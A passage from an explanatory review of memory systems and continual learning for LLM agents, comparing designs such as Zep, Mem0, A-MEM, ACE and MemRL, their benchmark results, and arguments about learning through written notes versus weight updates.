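This keeps the store small, but no search on Thursday can find a fact that the model failed to extract on Monday.

Zep stores facts as a graph. People, objects and concepts are nodes, and a labelled link such as "takes amounts in" connects the claims form to cents. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes three layers in Zep: the original messages, the facts extracted from them, and summaries of groups of related nodes. Every link has four timestamps. Two record when the fact started and stopped being true, and the other two record when the system added the fact and marked it as expired.

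Suppose the claims form takes cents from 1 January and switches to euros on 1 June. The agent learns about cents on 4 May and about the switch on 9 June. If it records all four dates, it can work out what the form takes now, what it took in May, and that its records still listed cents on 5 June, which would explain a week of wrong claims.

The dates help only if the search uses them. According to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), Zep searches by meaning, by keyword and along the graph's links at the same time, then merges and re-ranks the results. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time at this stage, so a question about May might still return facts from June.

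A-MEM is modeled on the Zettelkasten, a system of cross-referenced index cards. As *Beyond Dialogue Time* describes it, each memory is a note with keywords and tags. When a new note arrives, A-MEM links it to related notes and can revise them. A search first finds the notes closest in meaning and then follows their links. A note about cents on the claims form might lead the agent to one about the same supplier's invoice form, even if the two share few words. Revising notes is riskier than linking them, because a mistaken new note can lead A-MEM to change older notes that were correct.

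### Plain files and commercial products

Some developers use ordinary files instead of a special database. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the model keeps its notes in a directory of files. The harness adds an instruction to check this directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context window could be reset at any moment. To change a fact, the model supplies the exact old text and its replacement. The edit fails if the old text is missing or appears more than once, which guards against changing the wrong line.

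For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session should start by reading both and end by updating the log, and the agent should mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end. Anthropic also suggests periodically deleting files that have not been opened for a long time. This keeps the directory tidy, but it would also delete correct notes that are rarely needed, such as one about a form that staff use once a year.

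Coding agents combine such notes with files that people write. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* treats the memory files of current coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, as one form of the principle behind MemGPT, that an agent manages its own memory. Other companies have added similar features to general assistants and developer tools. Zhou and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2025 announcement of memory for its Copilot assistant and OpenAI's 2026 guide to personalising agents with long-term notes.

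Several agents can also share one store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a beta feature of its hosted agent service in which a store appears to each agent as a folder. Anything one agent writes is available to every other session that uses the store. A developer might give each customer a private store and also attach a shared, read-only store of company rules. One store can hold 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. That is fifty times the size of a million-token context window, so an agent has to choose files by their names and contents.

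If two programs sharing a store read the same file and both save changes, the second can erase the first one's work. A program that edits a store through Anthropic's interface can prevent this by sending a fingerprint of the version it read with the edit. If the file has changed since then, the service rejects the edit and the program has to read the file again. A full store rejects new files, so developers have to delete old ones, attach another store, or run an offline review that writes a condensed copy.

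### Changed facts, contradictions and deletion

The designs differ most when the world changes. Suppose the claims form switches from cents to euros and the agent learns about it.

| Design | What the system does with the new fact | What remains of the old fact |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Adds it as another observation | The old observation, which competes with the new one at retrieval |
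| MemGPT | The model can rewrite its block of key facts | The original messages, still searchable |
| Mem0 | The model updates or deletes the closest matching fact | Nothing in the fact store |
| Zep, and the graph version of Mem0 | Adds a new link and marks the old one invalid | The old link, with its dates |
| A-MEM | Adds a linked note and may revise related notes | Whatever the revisions leave |
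| Plain files | The agent or a person edits the line | Nothing, unless the service keeps earlier versions |

Overwriting the old fact makes the store simplest to read, but the agent can no longer explain why it entered cents in May. Keeping both facts preserves that history, but every later search has to separate current facts from expired ones.

A contradiction is harder to handle than a change. When a form switches units, the old and new facts are each true for their own period. When two employees give different answers about the same form on the same day, at least one of them is wrong, and the dates can't be used to determine which. Many systems favor the newest statement. Mem0 prompts the model to delete memories that new information contradicts, and Zhou and colleagues report that another system, SimpleMem, resolves contradictions by favoring the later timestamp. Under either rule, one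 careless message can replace a correct fact. The model may also mistake compatible facts for a contradiction. "The travel form takes cents" and "the supplier form takes euros" are both true, but their embeddings are close, and a model that overlooks the names of the forms could delete the first when it stores the second.

Deleting personal information takes more than removing one entry. In MemGPT, a fact removed from the window's block of key facts remains in the message database. Zep keeps the content of links it has marked invalid. Anthropic's shared stores keep old versions of a file for at least 30 days, even after someone deletes the file, so a developer who needs to remove a leaked password also has to erase it from each earlier version. Summaries and conclusions based on the deleted record may also repeat it. The references in *Generative Agents* would let a program find the conclusions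 that cite a given memory, but a running summary has no such references.

### Twelve systems compared by component

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve memory systems and two simpler methods on the same tasks. The simpler methods were putting the whole history in the context window and searching the raw text with embeddings. They also changed individual components while keeping the rest of a system the same. The table shows how often answers contained the correct text after a fact about the user had changed, and the average time per question. That time includes building the memory and comes from a broader set of questions.

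| System | How it stores memories | Correct after a change (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Graph with dates | 44.4 | 155.1 |
| Cognee | Graph of entities and relations | 37.8 | 116.5 |
| MemoryOS | Layers, dropping segments that are old and rarely used | 35.6 | 28.6 |
| MemTree | Tree with summaries above details | 31.1 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 26.7 | 17.9 |
| Mem0 | Separate facts | 15.6 | 35.9 |
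| LightMem | Log with timestamps | 15.6 | 3.7 |

Putting the whole history in the context window scored 20.0%, as did plain embedding search. Mem0 and LightMem did worse than using no memory system. Graph-based systems handled changed facts best but took minutes per question. MemTree took about a tenth as long as Zep, because adding a memory changes only one path through its tree.

The percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the test probably had only 45 questions. In that case, Zep's lead over Cognee is three answers, and only the large gaps in the table are informative.

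Keeping the original words worked best in the component tests. Zhou and colleagues ran LightMem with the user's messages stored in full, with filler words removed, and as summaries. On one set of long conversations, LightMem scored 38.9 for overlap with the correct answers using the full text, 38.6 using the trimmed text and 15.6 using the summaries. On a second set, which has more questions about exact details, it answered 26.0% of questions correctly with the full text, 10.7% with the trimmed text and 11.7% with the summaries. More elaborate structure added little once the content was stored. A deeper tree raised MemTree's score from 23.0% to 23.3%, and a graph lowered Mem0's from 9.3% to 8.3%.

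Extracting memories more selectively sometimes hurt performance badly. MemOS, a system that combines several kinds of storage, has a fast mode for saving memories and a more selective one. The selective mode cut its overlap score on the first set from 40.8 to 5.0 and raised its accuracy on the second only from 20.7% to 22.3%. Improving search was safer. SimpleMem's score rose from 17.0% to 21.7% when the model planned its search before running it, though adding a reflection step brought no further improvement.

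Searching by similarity alone still works poorly for older evidence. As the evidence moved further back in the conversation, the overlap score for plain embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4. The scores for Cognee, MemOS and MemoryOS fell much less.

Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, reported that it beat every existing memory system they tested, with a 26% relative lead over OpenAI's, and that its graph version scored about 2% higher still. In Zhou and colleagues' later comparison, Mem0 came near the bottom. These results are hard to reconcile, but the studies used different settings, models and scoring methods, so neither directly refutes the other. Both groups also have a stake in the results. Two of the researchers behind the later comparison work at MemTensor and helped create MemOS, which did well in several of the tests.

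### What recall tests measure

The two sets of conversations come from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the tests that developers of memory systems cite most. LoCoMo has ten long conversations between two people about their daily lives. Some of its questions need one fact, and others need several facts or the order of events. LongMemEval uses many separate chat sessions. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, it also tests whether a system keeps up with changed facts and declines to answer when it has no evidence.

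In the main comparison by Zhou and colleagues, MemOS had the best exact-match score on LoCoMo, at 11.5%, and Zep had the best result on LongMemEval, at 48.0% as judged by another language model. These figures depend heavily on the settings, so a single LoCoMo score quoted without them gives very little information. In the component tests, MemOS scored either 25.5% or 2.5% on the same LoCoMo measure, depending on how it saved memories.

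Scoring is part of the problem. Chhikara and colleagues point out that a measure based on shared words gives a high score to "Alice is born in July" when the right answer is "Alice was born in March". A model that judges meaning avoids this error, but its judgments vary, so they ran each test ten times. They also left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because the dataset had no reference answers for them, so their LoCoMo results don't show how often Mem0 invents an answer.

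LoCoMo is also short by current standards. Its conversations average 26,000 tokens, about an eighth of a 200,000-token window, so a model can read each one whole. The test can show that a store costs less to run or is better organised, but it doesn't include histories too long for the window, which are what external memory is meant for.

In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to averaging over unrelated questions. They took 835 items about 20 simulated users, most of them facts and some deliberately missing or false, and asked several questions about each at different points as the history grew. Questions might cover someone's current job, their earlier job, or how their job had changed. Others were about things the user had never mentioned, or contained a false claim for the system to correct.

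Systems with similar averages failed in different ways. Late in the history, A-MEM answered 30.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, and BM25, a standard keyword search, answered 32.0%. But BM25 corrected 76.7% of false claims, while A-MEM corrected only 20.1%. Mem0 correctly declined to answer 99.3% of questions about unmentioned facts, so a test that rewarded only caution would rank it first. But it corrected only 14.6% of false claims, mostly because it declined to answer those as well.

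Every system did poorly on questions about how a fact had changed. HippoRAG-v2, which searches text through a graph, was the best at reporting old facts. It scored 50.9% on earlier states and 45.4% on the current state, but 13.4% on questions about change. Mem-T, the best system on those questions, scored only 19.8%. A system may retrieve a user's old job and new job separately and still fail to put them in order.

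Long and colleagues conclude that systems fail mainly because they don't use available evidence. They checked whether a simple embedding search could find the session with the answer to each of 300 questions. The search failed for only 21. For another 220, the search could find the session but the system answered incorrectly, and the system answered the remaining 59 correctly. When they gave the evidence directly to the model, it correctly answered more than 80% of the failed questions.

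This shows that the questions were answerable, but not that the systems had the evidence and ignored it. The simple search ran over the original sessions, while a system such as Mem0 answers from extracted facts and may already have discarded the relevant sentence. Finding the right session is also easier than finding the right line in it. So in some of the cases the study counts as failures to use evidence, the system actually failed to store or select it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on their choice of search method. Most of the systems also used GPT-4o mini to write the answers, and a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

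### Recall without learning

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an agent has learned from its work. LoCoMo and LongMemEval use direct questions about what people said, and each question indicates what to look for. In the expense case, the agent has a hotel bill and a blank field, and nobody asks it which unit the form takes. It has to recognise that a past error is relevant before it can search for the record of that error.

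The tests also rarely involve the results of an agent's own actions, so a system that saves every message and never changes its behaviour could get full marks for recall. Zhou and colleagues included one test closer to real work, in which the agent carries out a series of interdependent database operations, and the ranking changed. MemoChat, which had scored 8.9% on changed facts, completed the most tasks at 55.4%, while keeping the full history in the context window gave the most exact matches. Both kept the sequence of operations, which extracted facts often leave out.

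Conversation tests also treat what a user said as the right answer, but most of a working agent's records describe things the agent tried, some of which failed in ways that became clear only later. For example, an agent may accurately remember that a form accepted a claim, but if the accounts department later disallows the claim, that memory will not help the agent unless something connects it to the department's decision.

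## Turning outcomes into written lessons

To help agents learn through text, researchers try to link each record of past work to its eventual result, such as the accounts department's decision to reject a claim. The agent or a second model then writes down what the result implies for later tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement in the agent's performance comes from reading better text.

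### From an attempt to a lesson

The agent attempts a task and gets feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a reviewer's comment. A model then reads the record of the attempt and the feedback, and tries to identify what caused the result. The harness stores the conclusion as a lesson and adds it to the context window when a similar task comes up.

A lesson is an interpretation, so it can be wrong even when the log is accurate. After one rejection, the expense agent might conclude that all of the company's forms take cents.

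Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of agents that write software, treat each lesson as a proposal. They describe the agent after $t$ rounds of learning as $A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is its notes, skills and tools, $H_t$ is the harness and $\theta_t$ is the model's weights. Each round produces a record $\tau_t$ and feedback $f_t$, from which the system proposes a changed agent:

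$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the system accepts the proposal} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Most of the methods in this section change only $S_t$. Deciding whether to accept a lesson is hard because the result of one task does not settle whether the lesson is sound. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful repair can produce an overgeneralised lesson, while a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. A system that accepts lessons immediately can use them on the next task, but it is more likely to adopt a rule based on a single case than a system that waits for more evidence.

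### Reflexion, Voyager and ExpeL

Three systems from 2023 established most of the ideas that later work uses. The first, *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, has an agent retry a task after reading its own comments on earlier failures. One test used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf. The harness prompted the agent to write a comment when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions, and stored at most three comments at a time. After 12 rounds, the agent had solved 130 of 134 tasks.

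Each comment concerned one task, and the agent used it when retrying that task. The result shows that a model can use written feedback to correct its own failures, but not that it would do better on a new task.

Wang, Xie and colleagues built *Voyager* to reuse skills from earlier tasks. GPT-4 wrote short programs that controlled a character in the video game Minecraft, then revised them using error messages and reports on the state of the game. Another call to GPT-4 checked whether the character had completed the task. If it had, the system saved the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could call from the new program. A program for building a furnace could therefore use an earlier one for mining stone.

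Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier methods its developers tested. Removing the check before saving reduced the number of items by 73%.

A stored program is more dependable than advice because it performs the same steps every time, but this becomes a drawback when the environment changes. If the claims form switched to euros, a script that converts amounts to cents would keep doing so, whereas a model reading a note about cents might detect that the field's label has changed.

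*ExpeL*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, extracts general rules in ordinary language. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks and retries the ones it fails. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns across groups of successes. It can add or edit rules, or vote existing ones up or down. A new rule starts with two points, and the system removes it when its score reaches zero. On a new task, the agent reads the rules and records of similar successes, and gets only one attempt. This is a better test of learning than *Reflexion*'s, since the agent has never seen the task before.

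### Routines, cheatsheets and strategies

*Agent Workflow Memory*, from Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), stores routines for using websites. A model reads the record of a completed task and extracts the steps that would recur in similar tasks, replacing specific details with placeholders. For example, it might turn a session in which the agent looked up one hotel on a map into a routine for finding any place by name. A later routine for finding a place's postcode can build on that one. The system can extract routines in advance from human-annotated examples, or during use from the agent's own work. When it uses the agent's own work, it saves a routine only if another model judges that the agent succeeded.

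*Dynamic Cheatsheet*, by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), keeps a single document of strategies, worked solutions and pieces of code. After each question, a model reviews the answer without seeing the correct one, then rewrites the document. In tests on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4o wrote a short program to try every combination, saved it in the document and used it on the remaining puzzles.

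*ReasoningBank*, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), stores each strategy as a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. A model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. For a new task, the system retrieves the stored items whose embeddings are most similar to the task's. It can also run several attempts at the same task and compare them, which makes it easier to see which choices led to better results.

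The developers of these systems report large gains over the same kind of agent without lessons:

| System | Test | Without lessons (%) | With lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reflexion* | HumanEval, short programming problems | 80 | 91 |
| *ExpeL* | ALFWorld, household chores | 40 | 59 |
| *Agent Workflow Memory* | WebArena, tasks on simulated websites | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| *Dynamic Cheatsheet* | Game of 24, with GPT-4o | 10 | 99 |
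| *ReasoningBank* | WebArena, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |

These numbers come from different models and different tests, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems. The *Reflexion* agent could run tests and revise its program before submitting it, while the baseline model answered once. The Game of 24 is close to an ideal case, because one saved program solves every puzzle. *ReasoningBank* gained less with stronger models, 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Websites vary more than arithmetic puzzles, and a lesson from one task may be of little use in the next.

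Companies have started to offer similar features. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes "procedural memory", a feature of Microsoft's service for building agents. The feature analyses past activity for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps, and turns them into procedures that specify when to use an approach and what to check. Microsoft reported an improvement of about 5% on two tests of agents, well below most of the figures in the table.

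### Context collapse and itemised edits

A system that rewrites its whole document after every task can lose most of its accumulated lessons in one step. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse. They saw it when they ran one such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated email, file and other applications. After 60 steps, the document contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no document.

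Full rewrites can also lose lessons gradually, much as repeated compaction loses a user's instructions, because the model must rewrite everything it keeps. The collapse on AppWorld was far more abrupt and removed over 99% of the text at once. It was a single case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses occur.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem that they call brevity bias. Methods that repeatedly revise a prompt to improve it tend to end up with short, generic instructions. In one example from software testing, these methods kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The expense agent's equivalent would be "fill in forms carefully", which is correct but too general to help.

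The ACE system keeps a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, short content such as a strategy or a common error, and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. ACE divides the work among three roles, all played by DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments. The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reviews the attempt and extracts lessons, in up to five rounds. The Curator turns those lessons into a small set of new or changed entries.

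Ordinary code then merges the changes into the playbook, so the model never has to reproduce the entries that stay the same. If the expense agent learns about a new invoice form, ACE adds one entry and leaves the note about cents on the travel form unchanged. ACE also compares the embeddings of entries and removes duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. This step carries some risk, because a correction and the fact it corrects can have similar embeddings and look like duplicates.

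ACE raised an agent's average AppWorld score by up to 17.1 points from 42.4, the agent's score without a playbook. It learned from the results of running the agent's code, without access to correct answers. It beat the other methods in the study by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis. It also adapted in 86.9% less time on average, partly because it did not have to rewrite the whole playbook.

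ACE relies on the model to find what it needs in a long playbook. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed instructions than with concise generalisations. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy that many models show in long contexts. *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a rival group, tested ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 on StreamBench, which measures learning from a stream of questions. The playbook grew past 130,000 tokens, and the average score was 0.17, compared with 0.60 for the model alone. On TRACE, a sequence of varied tasks, the playbook exceeded the model's 200,000-token window and the score fell to 0.05. On a test with customer-service conversations, however, ACE improved the success rate from 35.2% to 37.0%.

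These results come from a competing method, and ACE was supposed to remove redundant entries before its playbook outgrew the context window. Still, they show that protecting old lessons from deletion can leave the model with more text than it can read.

RIZZ sorts lessons into separate branches for different kinds of task and limits each prompt to 64,000 tokens. It saves an example only after an automatic checker approves the answer, and it records serious errors as specific "common mistakes" instead of turning them into general prohibitions. Goel and colleagues report gains of 3.3 points on StreamBench and 6.9 on TRACE. Their checker can compare each answer with a known correct one, but few deployed agents have a correct answer to compare against.

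### Learning a value for each memory

Most of these systems retrieve lessons by their similarity to the current task. In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that a similar memory isn't necessarily useful. Their system estimates from experience how well the agent does when it reads each memory.

A MemRL memory has three parts: the request that led to it, a summary of what the agent did, and a number $Q$, the expected reward from using the memory on similar requests. Retrieval begins with the memories whose requests are similar enough to the new one. If none qualifies, the model works without any. Otherwise, the system ranks the candidates by

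$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of the embeddings and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of past results. The hats mean that the system first rescales both quantities to show how far each candidate lies above or below the average. The top few memories enter the context window.

When the task ends, the environment returns a reward $r$, and the system updates every memory that the model read:

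$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the note about cents starts at 0.5. After a successful claim, its value rises to

$$0.5 + 0.3(1 - 0.5) = 0.65$$

If the next claim fails, it drops to

$$0.65 + 0.3(0 - 0.65) = 0.455$$

The same two results in reverse order would give 0.35 and then 0.545. The final value is higher because recent results count for more. This helps when the world changes. If the form switches to euros, two failures lower a trusted note from 0.9 to 0.44, even if no one tells the agent that the note is out of date.

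A fast response also makes the estimate noisy. Zhang and colleagues prove that its variance eventually stays within $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$ times the variance of the reward. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with a memory, the reward has a variance of 0.24. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the bound is about 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 0.21. The value could therefore easily vary between 0.4 and 0.8, enough to rank a good memory below a mediocre one. A smaller $\alpha$ gives steadier values but takes longer to demote an outdated note. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, so it does not cover the switch to euros.

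All the memories in the prompt receive the same reward, regardless of which one helped. If the expense agent reads the note about cents and an irrelevant one about hotel names, a successful claim raises the $Q$ value of both. $Q$ also doesn't measure how much a memory contributes. A useless note that always accompanies an easy form can approach a value of 1, because the agent would have succeeded anyway.

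MemRL still outperformed the alternatives in its developers' tests, which covered programming, household chores, operating-system and database work, and difficult exam questions. Over repeated passes through the same tasks, the share it solved at least once was on average 3.8% higher than that of MemP, the strongest competitor. A system can do well on that measure by trying different approaches, even if it does not succeed consistently. A comparison on new tasks, with the memories frozen, is more informative about learning. In that comparison, MemRL led by 2.8% on average and by 5.8% on household chores.

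### Reviewing memory between sessions

An agent that writes lessons while it works sees only one session at a time. It may record the same fact twice, or fail to notice that it has made the same error in ten sessions. A separate review can look across sessions and clean up the stored lessons while the agent is idle. Anthropic calls this "dreaming". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company announced the feature for its hosted agents at a developer conference in May.

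Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation describes a job that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A developer can add up to 4,096 characters of instructions, for example to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. The model usually spends several minutes or longer reading this material, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found across the sessions.

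The job never changes the original store. A developer can read the new store, attach it to future sessions, or delete it and keep using the old one. Dreaming rewrites a whole collection of notes at once, the operation that caused the collapse on AppWorld. If the model reduced a large store to a few lines, the developer would still have the original. The transcripts are a second safeguard because the model can check notes against them, a use that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) emphasises.

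Neither safeguard helps if nobody reviews the changes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can review them or let dreaming update memory automatically. Preferring the latest value also risks letting a mistaken message replace a correct fact, as in Mem0.

Evidence about the benefits was thin at launch. Anthropic's announcement says that Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the original rate, so the rise could have been from 10% to 60% or only from 1% to 6%. It also says that Harvey's agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools between sessions, which suggests that the useful lessons were quite specific.

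### Testing new strategies on recorded work

Dreaming produces text that a developer can inspect, but the only sure way to find out whether a lesson helps is to run the agent with it. This takes a lot of computation if each run involves thousands of attempts. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Google and two universities, instead uses records of past work, which requires less computation.

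In one system, agents search for better programs or mathematical constructions. Each attempt starts from scratch or from an earlier attempt, so a completed search forms a tree. A fixed evaluator scores each attempt. An exploration policy, which is a short program, determines which branches to continue, how many attempts to run in parallel and when to stop. After the search, the system can test a different policy on the recorded tree. Whenever the new policy selects a branch to continue, the system looks up the next recorded attempt and its score instead of running the agent and evaluator again.

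Suppose a search made 12 attempts in three branches of four, with these scores in order:

| Branch | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A new policy that opens each branch once and then follows the most promising one would make three first attempts and three more in branch B. It would reach the best score, 0.9, after 6 attempts instead of 12. Dream-RSI rewards policies that find good results with few attempts. For a policy that produces only one result, its measure reduces to

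$$V = a \cdot \frac{B - n}{B}$$

where $a$ is the policy's best score as a fraction of the best in the tree, $B$ is the total number of recorded attempts and $n$ is the number that the policy used. The new policy gets $1 \cdot \frac{6}{12} = 0.5$, and one that used all 12 attempts gets 0. A policy that stopped after its first attempt in branch A would get $\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.31$. The full formula combines results at several budget settings and subtracts a penalty for running attempts one after another.

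A model uses these results to rewrite the policy's code, then tests the new version on all the recorded trees. The system uses the best version for the next real search, which adds another tree to the collection. Only the policy's code changes, while the models and the evaluator stay the same. Since the current policy is among the candidates, the chosen version cannot score lower than it on the recorded searches.

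That guarantee covers only past attempts. The record contains one continuation for each attempt, so it can't show what would have happened if the agent had tried something else. A policy that would discover a new branch gets no credit for it, and one that fits the old trees may do badly on a new problem.

The results of real searches therefore matter more than the replay scores. On two tasks of speeding up programs for graphics processors, Dream-RSI needed 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts to match a fixed policy's final performance. On two others, with a similar search budget, it found programs that ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast. It also raised a harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line, by more than 8 points. Zheng and colleagues did not run the fixed policy for comparison on this test, because they estimated that it would cost over $100,000,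 so the gain may come from the long search itself and not from the improved policy.

In all of these tasks, an evaluator scores every attempt. A company could replay old expense claims in the same way only if its records showed which claims the accounts department eventually paid.

### The case for text over weights

Training is slower than writing a note, and it requires access to the weights. Goel and colleagues note that many developers can use a model only through its provider's interface, where changing the weights may be impossible or too expensive. Written lessons may be these developers' only option. A playbook can also be used with another model, whereas a weight update applies only to the model that received it.

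Learning through text can be expensive. On StreamBench, ACE processed about 284 million tokens at a cost of $292, compared with 5 million tokens and $8 for the model without lessons. RIZZ cost slightly less than the model without lessons. The difference depends mainly on how much text a system writes and how often the model reads it.

Written lessons are also easier to correct than trained weights, because a developer can read them and delete a bad one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that once training spreads experience across the weights, developers can no longer easily trace a behaviour to its source, delete a single item or set it to expire. Someone still has to read the written lessons to catch bad ones, and a lesson that looks sensible may still weaken an agent's safe behaviour.

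A developer can also restore an earlier version of a store. The paper contrasts this with continued training, which can damage a model's general abilities and has no reliable way to undo errors. Zhou and colleagues find that products for programmers likewise favour notes and harnesses that people can inspect and edit. They observe that changes at deeper levels affect more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. But restoring an earlier version does not undo everything that followed from a bad lesson. The agent may already have filed wrong claims or written further lessons based on it.

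An agent with fixed weights can still lose access to what it has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* uses the term "functional forgetting" for a memory that remains in the store but ranks too low for the agent to retrieve. This can happen more often as the store grows. The model also has to find and read a lesson each time it needs it, whereas a skill in the weights is available without a search and may extend to situations that no note describes. The paper therefore proposes keeping recent experience in an external store, where people can check it, and reserving training for skills that have proved stable and useful.

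## Updating the model's weights after deployment

People who want deployed agents to keep training their weights argue that text cannot hold most of what an experienced worker knows. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead a teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. Patel thinks no student would learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

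### What notes leave out

Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) draws on more than a hundred hours of building tools for his show. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, without anyone designing exercises for them. When he co-writes an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs are bad. Its suggestions improve after he rewrites them, but it loses this sense of his style when the session ends. A summary preserves only part of it. After Claude Code compacted a session into a summary, it would often reverse an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

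Retrieval is also difficult because an auditor's decision to question a claim may depend on combinations of amount, date, supplier and wording. The expense agent would have to know which past cases matter before it could search for them, whereas it could use a skill stored in its weights without searching.

An agent can also accumulate more experience than any context window can hold. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, because human data can't take them beyond what people already know. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. Even at 100 tokens per proof, the generated proofs would fill a million-token window 10,000 times.

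Silver and Sutton do not insist on weight updates, however. In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt by any means, including in context. They care more about the source of the feedback, and want rewards that measure an action's consequences, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of the action before its outcome is known. In the expense case, the reward would come from the accounts department's payment.

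Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that agents should learn through both their weights and their context. They say an agent with a frozen model must either let its memory store grow without limit or compress it so much that it may lose critical information, and that it can't adapt to fundamental changes in its data or its users' needs. Like *Memory-Centric Continual Learning*, the paper proposes keeping new experience in an external store and reserving training for more general skills. The agent would train occasionally, between tasks, by replaying its stored experience. They compare this to the human brain, in which the hippocampus records episodes quickly and the cortex absorbs general knowledge slowly. This is a position paper, and it doesn't show that the whole system works.

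The saxophone comparison is also weak because the student who reads the notes has never played, whereas a language model has already practised writing and programming during its training. The model is more like a professional saxophonist reading notes on how one band likes its arrangements, which could help a lot. Patel's co-writing sessions support this view, since the model picked up his style from a few rewritten paragraphs with its weights fixed and failed only to retain it.

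Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a reply to Patel's essay. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. He also suspects that simple fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than learning on the job holds agents back in most useful work.

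Forecasts differ accordingly. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him about the bottleneck. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel answered such optimism in a December 2025 essay by objecting to training skills in advance, and he later put much the same objection to Amodei. Grilo (2026) reposted the essay as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

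### Catastrophic forgetting

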